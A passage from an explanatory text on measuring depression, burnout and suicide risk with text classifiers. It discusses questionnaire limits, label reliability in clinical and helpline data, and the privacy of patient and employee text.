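Questionnaires work best in the setting they were designed for. The PHQ-9 was designed for primary care, and Shani and Stade cite evidence that its specificity and precision are low in specialist mental-health clinics. The questionnaire also leaves out some problems associated with depression, such as self-dislike and low libido. Respondents may lack insight into their condition or tend to agree with every statement.

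People also tend to present themselves favourably, even in anonymous surveys, according to research cited in *Detecting Burnout Among Undergraduate Computing Students with Supervised Machine Learning* (Yeskuatov, Foo and Chua, 2025). According to the same paper, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the most common burnout questionnaire, has no definitive cut-off. A study of burnout should therefore report results at several cut-offs, as the Swiss researchers did, or predict the score itself.

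Shani and Stade consider a structured or semi-structured interview by a clinician the best available measure. A routine diagnosis in a medical record is less reliable, because the doctor may never have asked about depression. If the same doctor wrote the diagnosis and the note, a classifier run on the note may detect only what the doctor had concluded.

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), trained operators assigned the labels during the calls. An operator can ask questions that a later reader can't, but one who suspects a risk will probably ask more about it, and a classifier could learn to recognise those questions, as one did with Ellie's questions. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* notes that crisis services vary dramatically in how consistently they follow guidelines that call for at least three questions about suicide, so a "low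 risk" label may mean that nobody asked the caller about it.

Experts can find such errors by reviewing a sample of the labels. For *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, three psychologists independently reviewed 600 chats that volunteers had labelled, 200 at each of three levels of risk.

### Obtaining the text, and the cost to privacy

Some people donate their own text, as the emergency-department patients did with their Facebook posts, but the friends and relatives they write about haven't agreed to take part. Removing names may not protect either group. *In their own words* doesn't publish the raw text that adolescents typed on their phones, because it could identify someone even without names and phone numbers.

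A secure enclave is a computer system in which researchers can analyse text but can't copy it out. This limits the number of copies, but the researchers can still read patients' most private statements. A model trained in the enclave can also reproduce passages of the text after it is taken out, as a generator of synthetic text can. Researchers often can't use commercial language models in an enclave because those models run on outside computers.

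Shani and Stade suggest sharing numerical features of the language instead of the raw text. Other teams could then test some classifiers, but they couldn't check the labels against what people wrote.

Hospitals and support services already hold large amounts of text. Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, used data on patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, studied anonymised conversations from Shout, a British charity's text line. Partnerships with such organisations can provide consecutive cases instead of volunteers, but patients may have agreed only to treatment.

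Cerebral's patients had to consent to telehealth care to use the chat. Stanford University's ethics board decided that the study did not count as research on human subjects and needed no further review. In daily use, the detector posted each flagged message to Slack, a workplace messaging service, with patient identifiers and a link to the patient's record.

Staff surveys are especially sensitive because an employer can promote or dismiss the people who answer. Even without names, an answer can identify the only night nurse on a ward. If managers see the raw answers or individual scores, they have a list of employees who may be ill, including anyone the classifier flagged by mistake. An outside institution can hold the texts and give the employer only totals for large groups.

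If the answers are anonymous, the occupational-health service can't phone a flagged employee, so its plan requires an outside body that holds the names. Researchers also need at least a code for each person to keep an employee's answers from different years together in either the training set or the test set.

Privacy also affects what people write. Employees who are candid in a university's anonymous study may write "All fine" when the same question comes from the personnel department. A classifier's score on answers given to the study is a poor guide to its score on answers given to the department, so test participants need the same promise of confidentiality that staff will get when the classifier is in use.
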